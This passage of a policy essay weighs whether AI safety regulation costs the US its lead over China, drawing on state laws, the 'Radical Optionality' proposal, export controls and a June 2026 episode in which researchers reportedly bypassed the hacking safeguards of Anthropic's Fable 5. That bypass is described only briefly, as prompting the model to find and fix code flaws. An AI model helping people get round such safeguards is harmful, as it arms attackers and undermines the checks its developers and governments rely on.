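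Differing state rules add some cost without adding much safety. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident under New York's law and 15 days under California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that laws on frontier AI use similar methods but differ in which companies and models they cover. In 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress turn recent state laws, including California's and New York's, into federal law and then stop states from adding their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI has an interest in avoiding stricter state laws, and a large company can bear compliance costs more easily than a new competitor. Still, a developer would be unlikely to ask for these duties nationwide if it thought they would make it lose the race.

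### When safety rules become expensive

Costs rise sharply when a rule covers a large part of the economy. The table shows similar hours per company for the federal reporting rule and California's two privacy rules. But the federal rule would have taken about 5,000 hours in total, while the Californian rules could take up to 25 million in their first year. California's official assessment, which assumes that not every business is affected, puts their first-year cost at about $1 billion. Rinehart estimates $22–35 billion over ten years, which seems too high, because the annual figures he quotes from the assessment add up to less than $4 billion. Even the lower figure is far more than any of the frontier rules would cost, and small businesses would pay much of it.

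Light duties have a low safety tax partly because they require little of developers, whereas other duties are expensive because they take compute or time. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required safety procedures before training, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that SB 53 left all of these out. SB 1047 would also have tied penalties to the cost of a model's compute. New York caps them at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. For a developer with revenue of $500 million, one violation would cost at most 0.2 per cent of revenue, which may be less than the cost of complying.

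The harm from a delay is easiest to judge against the American lead over China, which Fist and colleagues estimated in August at about eight months.

| Duty | Rough delay for a frontier developer | Share of an eight-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety plans and reporting incidents | Close to none | Close to none |
| Using 25% of compute for safety, up from 5% | About 2 months | A quarter |
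| Government approval that takes six months | 6 months | Three-quarters |

The middle row uses Gan's model, in which total compute doubles every six months. The duty would cut the compute available for everything else from 95 to 75 per cent of the total, and growth would make up the difference in about two months. The table assumes that only one side has to comply and that delaying a release also delays research. The second assumption will often be wrong, because a developer can work on its next model while officials examine the last one.

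A government without heavy rules may also end up delaying models. In 2026, no law required American companies to obtain a licence, yet the government restricted Claude Fable. Companies can plan for a review with a known deadline much more easily than for an emergency order.

### Three assumptions behind deregulation

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, attacks the idea that countries must give up safety rules to win. He calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if three assumptions hold:

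1. **Durable lead.** A short burst of speed produces a long-lasting advantage.
2. **Low drag.** Safety rules slow developers enough to matter, so removing them gives a useful gain in speed.
3. **Net strategic benefit.** Being first makes a country safer, even after counting the new dangers that come from moving fast with few safeguards.

All three have to be true, so Abiri needs to refute only one. He thinks they are all false.

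Abiri's evidence on whether leads last comes mainly from tests of American and Chinese models. On a website where users compare chatbots' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese model shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 to 0.3 percentage points during 2024. Abiri attributes the convergence to cheaper computing, openly released models and researchers who change jobs.

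From these numbers, the American lead seemed about to vanish, but it didn't. MMLU was a poor measure by then because the best models scored near its maximum. The lead of about eight months in August 2026 still supports Abiri's main point, because it is a matter of months, as he predicted, and not the unassailable position that the Regulation Sacrifice is supposed to secure. But the lead may matter more than he allows. If cyber capabilities double every five months, as Fist and colleagues say, an eight-month lead is a threefold difference in capability.

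Abiri's evidence on whether safety measures slow companies down comes mostly from other industries. Britain's financial regulator runs a "regulatory sandbox", where firms test new products under supervision. It authorised firms in the sandbox 40 per cent faster than usual, and those that completed their tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. The American drug regulator cut its median review time from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. IBM says that common standards for tracking the origin of data shortened its checks on data from other companies by 58 per cent.

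Some of this evidence is weaker than it appears. Firms that complete a sandbox are probably already better than average. The drug figures compare a slow review with a faster one, not with no review. Abiri presents an investor survey as early evidence about AI regulation, but the survey was about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies. His examples do show that a government can make a given level of safety less burdensome, for instance by hiring enough reviewers and setting deadlines.

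China is a better test of the claim that safety rules make a country lose the AI race. It has required security assessments for generative AI since 2023 and still has the second-strongest AI industry in the world. But Abiri reports that Baidu, a Chinese technology company, had to hold back its chatbot Ernie for about six months while regulators assessed it. Later models cleared the process within weeks once regulators had standardised the paperwork.

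There is also a little evidence from the United States. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and METR estimated this autumn that Anthropic, which is based in the state, was still speeding up. Nobody knows how fast Anthropic would have moved without the law, but its acceleration would be hard to explain if the law had severely held developers back.

Abiri accepts that badly designed rules can do serious harm. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, America's banking reform after the 2008 financial crisis, which he says raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. Ninety per cent of small banks reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering some kinds of loan. He concludes that how governments regulate matters far more than whether they do. This is sensible, but it limits his case against the second assumption to well-designed rules.

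The third assumption is the hardest to test. Abiri argues that unregulated development would spread tools for disinformation and hacking first, then for biological weapons, and might eventually produce AI that nobody controls. He has been partly right about hacking. Chinese developers are only months behind and model weights are still poorly protected, so if a country builds a strong hacking model first, its rivals can soon copy or steal it.

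The evidence on biological weapons is less clear. Abiri also tends to play down that being first has some security value. If defenders get a powerful hacking model eight months before attackers do, they can use it to find and fix flaws. But this works only if the developer tests the model, controls who has access and keeps the weights from leaking, so the benefit of a lead depends partly on safety measures.

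The first of the three assumptions is false in its strong form. The second is mostly false for light duties on a few developers, but can be true for broad or slow ones. The third depends on what a country does with its lead. Abiri's evidence is enough to reject the claim, made by many politicians, that safety rules in general make a country lose the race, but not to show that any particular rule's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

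### Does trust speed up adoption?

Supporters of regulation often say that safety measures recover their costs because people use technology they trust. The reasoning is plausible. A hospital may refuse to buy an AI system if it doesn't know how often the system makes mistakes, and an independent test would help persuade it to buy. A serious accident could also turn voters against AI, including the useful kinds. Jackson makes both arguments but gives no data on how much trust increases adoption.

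Surveys don't settle the question. In one that Abiri cites, 57 per cent of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main thing that would make digital-asset markets grow. But this is opinion about another industry, and investors who want clear rules may still object to strict ones. The results for Britain's sandbox are more useful evidence because investors there risked their own money. However, the firms were financial start-ups, and the regulator had already selected them.

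Companies' use of AI suggests that distrust isn't the main obstacle to adoption at present. Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies that already use AI. Almost a quarter were using AI agents at least moderately, but only a fifth had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Many companies apparently go ahead without good safeguards, although the survey leaves out companies that distrust AI too much to try it.

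Another rough check is that European and American businesses use AI at almost the same rate. This suggests that strict rules don't greatly discourage adoption and that trust doesn't greatly increase it, but the two effects could be cancelling each other out, and Europe differs from the United States in many other ways. A better test would compare similar hospitals or firms before and after some of them gained access to independently tested AI.

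### Competing on benefits minus losses

Brian Jackson, a researcher at RAND, argues that a country's long-run position depends on the income and power it gains from AI minus what it loses to accidents and misuse, added up over many years. A country that reaches powerful AI first could therefore end up behind a slower one that suffers less damage.

Jackson expects AI accidents to be a permanent problem, based on a theory by the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and are so closely connected that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. AI agents that place orders, move money and manage power grids would add to both problems in systems that already have them. Prevention is still worthwhile, but Jackson thinks countries also need to be good at containing accidents and recovering from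 them.

He describes four possible worlds. AI brings large benefits in all of them, and only the losses change.

| Scenario | What goes wrong | What resilience is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Large net benefit | Occasional incidents, mostly small and local | A slightly better result |
| 2. Small net benefit | Bigger or more frequent incidents, some of which spread | A late starter could overtake the leader |
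| 3. Small net loss | Frequent large incidents that spread between firms and countries | It could decide who gains and who loses |
| 4. Large net loss | Near-catastrophic damage, short of human extinction | Survival may depend on it |

In the two middle scenarios, Jackson imagines a runner-up that starts late but has 5 per cent lower losses than the leader. In the second scenario, the runner-up eventually overtakes the leader. In the third, it makes a tiny gain each year while the leader falls further into deficit. The 5 per cent figure is notional, not an estimate of how much resilience reduces losses.

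How long the runner-up needs depends on the size of the losses. Suppose the leader gains B a year from AI and loses C. A rival starts d years later, with the same gains but with losses that are lower by a share r. The rival catches up, counting from the leader's start, after

T = d + d × (B − C) / (r × C) years.

The leader has built up d × (B − C) before the rival begins, and the rival then closes the gap by r × C each year.

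If a leader gains 100 a year and loses 90, its net benefit is 10 a year. A rival with the same gains but 5 per cent lower losses loses 85.5 and keeps 14.5. If the rival starts five years late, it begins 50 behind and closes the gap by 4.5 a year, so it catches up about 16 years after the leader started. If the leader loses only 50 a year, the rival begins 250 behind and closes the gap by 2.5 a year, so it catches up 105 years after the leader started.

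| Leader's yearly losses | Leader's net benefit | Rival's net benefit | Catches up if it starts 5 years late | Catches up if it starts 8 months late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 14.5 | 16 years | 2 years |
| 70 | 30 | 33.5 | 48 years | 6 years |
| 50 | 50 | 52.5 | 105 years | 14 years |
| 10 | 90 | 90.5 | 905 years | 121 years |

With a five-year delay, the argument is strong only where AI's harms nearly match its benefits. Finance ministries usually value future gains less than present ones, which weakens the argument further. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the rival takes about 20 years to catch up when losses are 90, and never does when they are 50.

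A shorter delay helps the more resilient rival. If it trailed by eight months, like the gap between American and Chinese models, it would overtake the leader in 14 years even if losses were only half of the gains. That is still a long time in AI, and the leader could learn from its accidents and copy the rival's precautions.

The third scenario covers a narrow range of cases. A 5 per cent advantage turns a yearly loss into a gain only if the leader's losses are between 100 and about 105. Above that, both countries lose money, though the rival loses less.

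Jackson's argument also holds only if harm stays mostly in the country that causes it. If an AI-driven cyberattack spreads through shared software, the careful country suffers too, and its losses may be close to the leader's. He recognises this and recommends "firebreaks" that stop incidents from spreading. Examples include hourly limits on the orders an AI agent can place, narrow permissions for agents, and manual controls that a power company can fall back on. Firms and public services would pay for most of these, so the firebreaks needn't slow frontier developers.

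Whether spending on resilience is worthwhile depends on how large the losses are. With the same numbers, cutting losses by 5 per cent saves 4.5 a year when losses are 90, but only 0.5 when they are 10. A programme that costs 1 a year pays for itself only if losses are above 20. Jackson judges that AI incidents so far have caused fairly modest damage, mostly to the people and organisations responsible, and that his first scenario is probably the best that countries can hope for. This supports starting with the cheapest firebreaks and adding more if losses grow. To know whether losses are growing, a government has to record what AI incidents cost, including those that companies would rather not disclose.

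## What should a government build before it knows which rules it will need?

A government can only learn what AI incidents cost if it sets up a way to collect reports before most of the incidents happen. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, apply similar reasoning to AI policy as a whole. They work at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now, while paying for the staff, information and legal tools they would need to regulate well later. Their strategy is to buy option value, and they start from four assumptions:

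1. Transformative AI, with effects at least as large as those of the agricultural or industrial revolution, could really arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how best to handle them.
3. A technology this powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the capacity for that oversight takes years, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

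The fourth assumption fits the long lead times for hiring and security clearances. But if Christiano is right that superintelligence could arrive within a year, much of the new capacity would come too late.

### The case against the two alternatives

Winter and Bullock think people who would rather leave AI to the market usually assume, without saying so, that it won't become very powerful. Winter and Bullock accept that overregulation of nuclear power probably caused many deaths, because dirtier power stations kept running. But hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. If AI turns out to have comparable military uses, governments will eventually step in, and an unprepared government will probably do it badly.

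The other alternative is strict regulation now, such as a licence for every new model. Winter and Bullock object that research would continue in authoritarian states, and that advanced AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. They also think governments are bad at predicting technology. For example, Congress passed a law on home taping in 1992, and personal computers soon made most of it obsolete. In a podcast discussion (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock 2026, *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*), they add that Europe's precautionary approach risks producing rules that regulators lack the expertise to enforce.

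The case against relying on the market is stronger than the case against early rules. One obsolete law is weak evidence that early rules usually fail. Winter and Bullock also assume that new technologies have usually been good for society in the long run. They admit this is a rough heuristic, and it is little help with a technology that, in the worst case, people might not survive.

Their last, practical argument is that supporters of strict rules should back these measures anyway, because tougher ones, such as a moratorium on data centres, had "no realistic chance" of becoming law soon. New York's pause on permits for the largest sites shows that this was too confident.

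### Finding out what developers are doing

Winter and Bullock put information first. Transparency duties make companies publish information, which lets academics and campaigners check it. Reporting duties make them send information to a government office, which can receive more sensitive details without exposing trade secrets.

| Rule | What developers have to produce | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
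| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | A plan for managing catastrophic risks, and reports of safety incidents | The public gets the plan; the state gets the incident reports |
| EU Code of Practice | A detailed safety and security framework, and a report on how each model complies with it | In some cases, the European AI Office |
| Proposed federal rule, since abandoned | Results of internal safety tests, and the measures that protect model weights | The Commerce Department |

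The state laws mostly require companies to publish documents that they already published voluntarily. The federal rule would have given officials information that the public never sees. Winter and Bullock say the companies concerned didn't object to the basic idea. They describe the burden as about five companies each sending one email every few months, which is well below the official estimate.

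A published plan is of limited use if nobody checks that the company follows it, so Winter and Bullock want independent auditors to judge both the plan and the company's compliance. Audits cost companies more, but some leading developers have asked for them.

Employees are another source of information. California protects workers who report a broken law, but releasing a dangerous model may be legal. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws, and Winter and Bullock think a company could probably have legally released such a model without warning. SB 53 also protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address them. An engineer on another team who noticed the danger would have less protection. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who tell a federal agency about any substantial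 and specific danger to public safety, even if no law had been broken.

The information then has to reach people who can use it. Companies may need legal assurance that sharing safety findings with one another won't violate antitrust law. Agencies need secure channels between them, and so do allied governments. Officials can't easily arrange any of this during an emergency.

### Definitions that can keep up

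Any law on frontier AI has to define which models or companies it covers. California's SB 1047, the bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, then one of the best reasoning models. The final training run of the base model underneath it apparently cost less than $6 million, or 6 per cent of the threshold. (That figure leaves out earlier experiments, so the full cost was higher.)

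As training gets cheaper, a threshold based on its cost misses more capable models. If the cost of reaching a given capability halved every year, a model that costs $800 million to train today would cost $100 million in three years, and SB 1047's $100 million threshold would no longer cover it. Correcting that number would have required a new law. Winter and Bullock would rather let an agency write the definition and update it. But companies then couldn't be sure who would be covered the next year, and the $100 million figure was probably there to reassure start-ups. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have a similar weakness. Their main duties depend on a company's revenue, so a small company with a very capable model could fall below the threshold.

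The EU gave its AI Office broad discretion to decide which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". But the AI Act itself fixes the model, not the company, as the thing to regulate, so it is often unclear whether a developer that modifies a model has made a new one and so taken on a full set of new duties.

Rules can also be flexible about timing or method. An "if-then" rule takes effect only when a specified event occurs, such as a test showing that a model has a dangerous capability. Management-based rules require companies to reduce a risk but let them choose how.

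### National AI institutes

Somebody in government has to run the tests and read the reports. The main bodies for this in the United States, Britain and the EU have quite different strengths.

CAISI, in the American Commerce Department, tests models that companies submit voluntarily. Anthropic and OpenAI have done so since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. Britain's AISI also tests models before release, shares results with CAISI and sometimes runs joint tests with it. Bullock (2026) reports that AISI has ten times CAISI's funding. Because the American economy is roughly eight times as large as Britain's, Britain spends about 80 times as much relative to national income. Two British governments have made hiring researchers from frontier laboratories one of AISI's performance targets. The European AI Office has more formal authority than CAISI or AISI,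 since it can receive documents under the Code and decide which models fall under the strictest rules. But most frontier developers are American, which limits what the office can learn about the most advanced models.

Winter and Bullock want CAISI to have a mandate written into law, more money and higher pay for its staff. They also suggest a reserve corps of private-sector experts the government could call in during an emergency. They argue that the EU should hire faster and resist pressure to balance nationalities among its staff. They also want detailed voluntary security standards covering the whole process of developing frontier AI. A government could make compliance a condition of grants and contracts, as the Pentagon does with its cybersecurity certification.

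They would also keep existing state laws until Congress has a replacement. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023, so passing a ban before federal rules existed might have left the country without AI rules for years.

### Is almost any spending justified?

The "radical" part of the strategy is how much to spend. The April draft of the essay calls for "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital". The published version, as quoted in Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic's Jack Clark, replaces "almost unlimited" with "extraordinary". The draft argues that even a 5 per cent chance of some benefit would justify the cost "a thousand times over".

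Let C be the cost of a measure, p the chance that it works and B its value if it does. It is worth buying if

p × B > C.

With p at 5 per cent, B has to be more than 20 times C, so a $100 million programme has to produce more than $2 billion in benefits when it works. If the outcome of the AI transition is worth $100 trillion, that is an improvement of only 0.002 per cent, which is easy to believe. To be justified a thousand times over, the programme would have to produce $2 trillion, or a 2 per cent improvement. Few hiring schemes can be expected to do that, and having "some positive impact" is not enough to show that one would.

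The argument also leaves out the chance of harm. A measure with a 5 per cent chance of helping and a 5 per cent chance of doing equal damage has an expected value of zero before anyone counts its cost. Winter and Bullock do tell governments to avoid counterproductive measures and burdens on innovation. But by the same arithmetic, huge stakes magnify those burdens too, so it isn't enough to call a burden negligible. If a reporting duty reduced a $100 trillion benefit by 0.01 per cent, it would cost $10 billion.

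A measure that passes the test may still be a bad choice, because good engineers and political capital are scarce even when money isn't. An institute that can't fill the posts its first billion dollars pays for would gain little from another billion.

Winter and Bullock concede that their measures would be mostly redundant if AI progress levelled off. The government would then have lost roughly the money it spent. For a well-funded testing institute, that amount is small, so the policy is low-regret. A finance ministry should treat almost unlimited spending as a bet on transformative AI.

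### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

Within two months of the essay, the American government faced the kind of decision its authors had in mind.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump orders agencies to design a voluntary testing framework within 60 days |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with safeguards against hacking |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the Treasury secretary that researchers have bypassed the safeguards |
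| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic takes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request |
| 1 July | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 return |

Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), agencies develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). The order explicitly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

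Ten days later the government used export rules to stop a release. Herrera and Nolan explain in *The week that changed AI* (2026) that American rules treat giving a foreigner access to a model as an export, even inside the United States. Anthropic needed the Commerce Department's approval for every foreign user, including its own foreign employees. It couldn't check its customers' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

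The two sides disagree about whether the danger was real. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The flaws it found were minor, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them. Administration officials considered Mythos more dangerous than any other model. Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a person familiar with the government's thinking, who said Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the shutdown by fixing the problem or pausing access.

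Anthropic has an interest in its version of events, though outside cybersecurity experts also wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same weakness. But a US official told Axios that when Anthropic presented its fixes, CAISI and the NSA judged them inadequate and asked for more (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026).

### Would better preparation have changed the outcome?

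More testing probably wouldn't have prevented the withdrawal. Anthropic says the US government, Britain's AISI and others had together spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards before launch. Anthropic had also told the government about the release several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company.

The government had no agreed way to judge a new finding. Amazon's warning reached the White House during a call about something else, and then went to the Treasury secretary. With a proper reporting channel, CAISI's engineers could have tested the bypass on several companies' models before anyone set a deadline. Anthropic says it got 90 minutes and no details, although an official told Axios that the two sides had talked for hours that morning. By 18 June, Anthropic and the government were reportedly working on a common framework for deciding which bypasses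 were seriously dangerous, work that would have been much more useful in May.

More technical staff might also have brought the models back sooner. Axios describes the weeks after the shutdown as a "multi-agency crash course in AI safety", with scores of meetings.

Preparation could have done less about the politics. The administration had already fought Anthropic over the Pentagon's use of its models and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. If that is right, a quick and competent test of Amazon's finding might not have stopped the shutdown. Better preparation would probably have made the restriction shorter and narrower, but whether it would have prevented the restriction is much less certain.

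A narrower restriction would also have needed a different law. Bullock told Herrera and Nolan that the export control letter was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress hadn't designed those powers for publicly available AI. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. But Winter and Bullock left broader emergency powers off their list because governments might abuse them, so the measures they did list would have given officials better information in June but no better way to act on it.

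### Can a government be trusted with the capacity?

The most common objection is that regulators with new tools will find reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that tests, reports and hiring aren't coercive powers, and that elected politicians can oversee the agencies. Clark supports their recommendations but doubts this reply, because a determined government can turn a mild authority into a far more forceful one. The James Madison Institute predicts that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool.

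The events of June support part of this objection. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning advocacy group Center for American Progress, argues that no developer can treat the framework as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely only after the administration approved. In July the administration began choosing which organisations get early access to new models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), although a White House official denied that it approves releases. But the government did all this without the capacity that Winter and Bullock propose, so keeping CAISI small didn't restrain the administration. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some in the industry now miss Biden-era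 regulation.

A related worry is democratic control, because an agency that can redefine "frontier model" answers to voters less directly than a legislature does. Winter and Bullock would limit what Congress delegates and rely on oversight by Congress and the White House. But White House oversight can't guard against overreach by the White House itself, which critics say happened in June. Congress also can't oversee rules it hasn't seen. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the administration reportedly finished the testing framework in early August but hadn't published it by mid-October.

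Winter and Bullock suggest that governments guard against deliberate abuse by using only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. This would help against an official who wants AI to do something plainly unlawful, but not against one who uses a lawful power to punish a critic.

Others would leave most of the work to private bodies. In the best-known proposals, by Dean Ball and by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, competing private regulators check AI companies, but a capable government office still has to license those regulators. A voluntary industry group can't force a company to follow a standard the company has rejected.

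None of these replies removes the risk that a president will use AI powers against an opponent. The Center for American Progress would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, as long as the executive discloses the decision, courts can review it and Congress can override it. Congress could write those limits before anyone agrees on which capabilities should trigger the power.

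## Is extending a lead over China a low-regret policy?

The export powers that the American government used against Anthropic in June exist to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, and in AI the main target is China. Using them to extend America's lead is the hardest strategy to defend as low-regret. Unlike better power lines or a testing institute, which take little from other countries, export controls work by holding another country back, and that country can respond.

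### The case for buying time

The Institute for Progress wants the United States to extend its lead mainly to gain time. If the United States were further ahead, its companies could move compute from automated AI research to safety and security without losing first place. Society would have longer to prepare before Chinese models gained the same dangerous abilities, and American negotiators would have more leverage in talks about shared risks. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, argues similarly in its scenarios for 2028 that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed if America has defended its compute advantage.

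| Step | American lead in model capability |
|---|---|
| Today, with about 10 times China's compute | About 8 months |
| Raise the compute advantage to well over 100 times | Several months more |
| Stop Chinese developers from training on American models' answers | About 7 months more |
| Everything together, in the best case | Over 2 years |

The first and third rows add up to 15 months, so tighter controls would have to add more than nine. A rough calculation shows what that would take. Suppose a country with R times less compute catches up once progress has made up the difference. If effective compute (the amount of compute multiplied by how efficiently developers use it) grows g-fold each year, the lead in months is

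T = 12 × log R / log g.

The Institute for Progress says training efficiency may be improving tenfold a year, and in Gan's model the amount of compute grows fourfold, so g is about 40. A tenfold compute advantage is then worth 7.5 months, and each further factor of ten adds as much again. A lead of two years would need about 160 times China's compute as well as a complete end to the copying. That is possible, but everything has to go right. (The close match with today's eight months may be partly luck, since talent and copying also affect the gap.)

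The formula also implies that a lead gets shorter as AI progress speeds up. If automated research produced a year's progress in six months, the same compute advantage would give a lead half as long, at the point when extra time was most needed.

Even the eight-month estimate is uncertain. A joint American and British assessment put Kimi K3, the best Chinese model this summer, about six months behind in hacking ability, according to a discussion published by CFR (the Council on Foreign Relations). Brookings says only "several months or more". The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that such figures usually measure how long ago the leader had what the follower has now. Estimating how long the follower will take to match today's best model requires a forecast. Developers also release models months apart, so the estimated gap depends on which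 two releases an analyst compares.

Comparing countries' total compute can also overstate a lead. The AI Futures Project once estimated that America had five times China's compute but would stay only three to six months ahead, because America's chips are split among many companies. If America had ten times China's compute and its largest developer used a tenth of America's total, a Chinese project that pooled all of China's chips would have as much compute as that developer.

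### How the controls are meant to work

The Institute for Progress estimates that American and allied factories make 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones. Yet American companies have only about ten times as much to use as Chinese companies do. Fist and colleagues attribute this to four gaps. The US government approves sales of some powerful chips, including Nvidia's H200, and smugglers bring in others. Foundries such as TSMC may be making chips for Chinese front companies. Chinese developers can also rent the best American chips through data centres abroad. The White House says Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on chips rented this way in Thailand. Fist and colleagues describe such rental as legal, but Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told CFR that the chips were banned.

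Three bills would close some of these gaps. A senior House Republican included them in the text of the annual defence bill on 8 December (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). Neither chamber had passed that text by the following day.

| Measure | How it should extend the lead | Legal position on 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on chip sales | Chinese developers have less compute | The government already restricts the best chips; the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months |
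| Chip tracking | Officials can find smuggled chips | The Chip Security Act would require it |
| Limits on renting chips | Chinese developers can't use them abroad | The defence bill would require a licence |
| Limits on chip-making equipment | Chinese factories make fewer and worse chips | Partial controls exist; the MATCH Act would press allies to tighten theirs |
| Measures against copying | Chinese developers have to repeat expensive training | Mostly companies' own terms of service; proposals include legal cover for sharing warnings |

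The equipment rules matter most in the long run. China still buys many deep-ultraviolet immersion machines, which print fine circuit patterns by shining light through a layer of water. Fist and colleagues consider these machines the most important chokepoint. McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld that Congress had softened the MATCH Act, but that the act would still stop exports of several critical tools.

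The chip ban has a large exception. Chinese buyers can still get the H200, one generation behind Blackwell, case by case (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Politics also explains much of the bills' progress. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar measure removed from last year's defence bill. This year's bills gained support after lawmakers questioned Nvidia's chief executive about whether restricted chips had reached China.

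### Would the leader spend the time on safety?

The argument depends on American companies using a longer lead for safety, and the Institute for Progress says only that they could. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with full information, the leader becomes more careful as its lead grows. But a leading American developer's nearest rival is usually another American developer. Holding China back by a year does not widen the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, so neither gains much room to slow down.

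The present lead isn't an encouraging precedent. American companies have been months ahead of Chinese ones for years, and the leading developers now use more compute to build their next models than to serve customers.

A longer lead would make it easier for a government to require caution. A six-month approval process would use up most of today's lead, but only a quarter of a two-year lead. But extending the lead has to come with a rule, or an agreement among the American developers, about how to use the extra time. Otherwise, export controls may simply give the same companies longer to race each other.

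Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete safety rules currently proposed would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent, which is tiny compared with America's tenfold compute advantage. If that is right, America can already adopt those rules without losing its lead. A longer lead is worth pursuing only if safety will at some point require a real slowdown, and a year or so might not be enough for that.

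### How much of China's progress is copying?

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions, then trains its own model to respond in the same way. This skips much of the reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error and which takes a lot of compute. American companies' terms of service restrict using distillation to build competing models, but the practice is common and not in itself illegal.

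Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and government documents, and found that Chinese organisations were using increasingly sophisticated methods to distil US models. How much they gain is disputed. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Each side has a reason to favour its account, because the more distillation explains Chinese success, the more that success looks like theft rather than skill.

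The seven-month figure comes from an unnamed source in the American industry, which wants protection from cheaper rivals. It also holds only if the countermeasures work, and any model open to millions of customers will answer some questions from people hiding their identities. Chinese developers would respond by putting more effort into their own training methods, so the gain would probably fade.

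Some countermeasures require so little effort that this uncertainty doesn't matter much. The Institute for Progress wants the government to assure companies that sharing warnings about suspicious accounts won't break antitrust law, and wants CAISI to write common guidelines for detecting distillation. A bill before Congress offers such protection, but only as a defence once a company is in court, so the Institute wants judges to dismiss these cases early. If distillation matters little, these measures will have wasted only a few officials' time. Strict identity checks on every foreign customer would do more harm, because they would slow the spread of American AI abroad.

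### Do chip controls build up China's chip industry?

*AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, from the US advisory firm American Global Strategies, argues that controls on general-purpose AI technology may no longer be useful, because as Chinese substitutes improve, each control loses American companies more sales and does less to limit China's capabilities. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, thinks chip restrictions delay China's production of advanced chips by "a handful of years" but can't prevent it indefinitely.

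When the United States refuses to sell finished chips to China, Chinese chipmakers gain customers who have no other supplier. Controls on chipmaking equipment by the United States and its allies have the opposite effect, because they slow those chipmakers' expansion. Banning chip sales while leaving equipment rules weak is therefore the combination most likely to backfire, which makes the softening of the MATCH Act more important than it looks.

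It is hard to say how much the controls have sped up China's efforts to build its own chip industry. Beijing was already spending heavily on domestic chips before Washington restricted AI chips in 2022, so some of today's effort would have happened anyway. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April that Chinese laboratories lack capital as well as chips.

For now, the loss of sales is smaller than American Global Strategies suggests. Chips are scarce, so if Nvidia can't sell one in China, it can usually sell it elsewhere, and Fist and colleagues point out that every chip sold to China is one that American organisations can't use. That argument would weaken quickly if demand for AI fell.

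### Does a threatened rival race harder?

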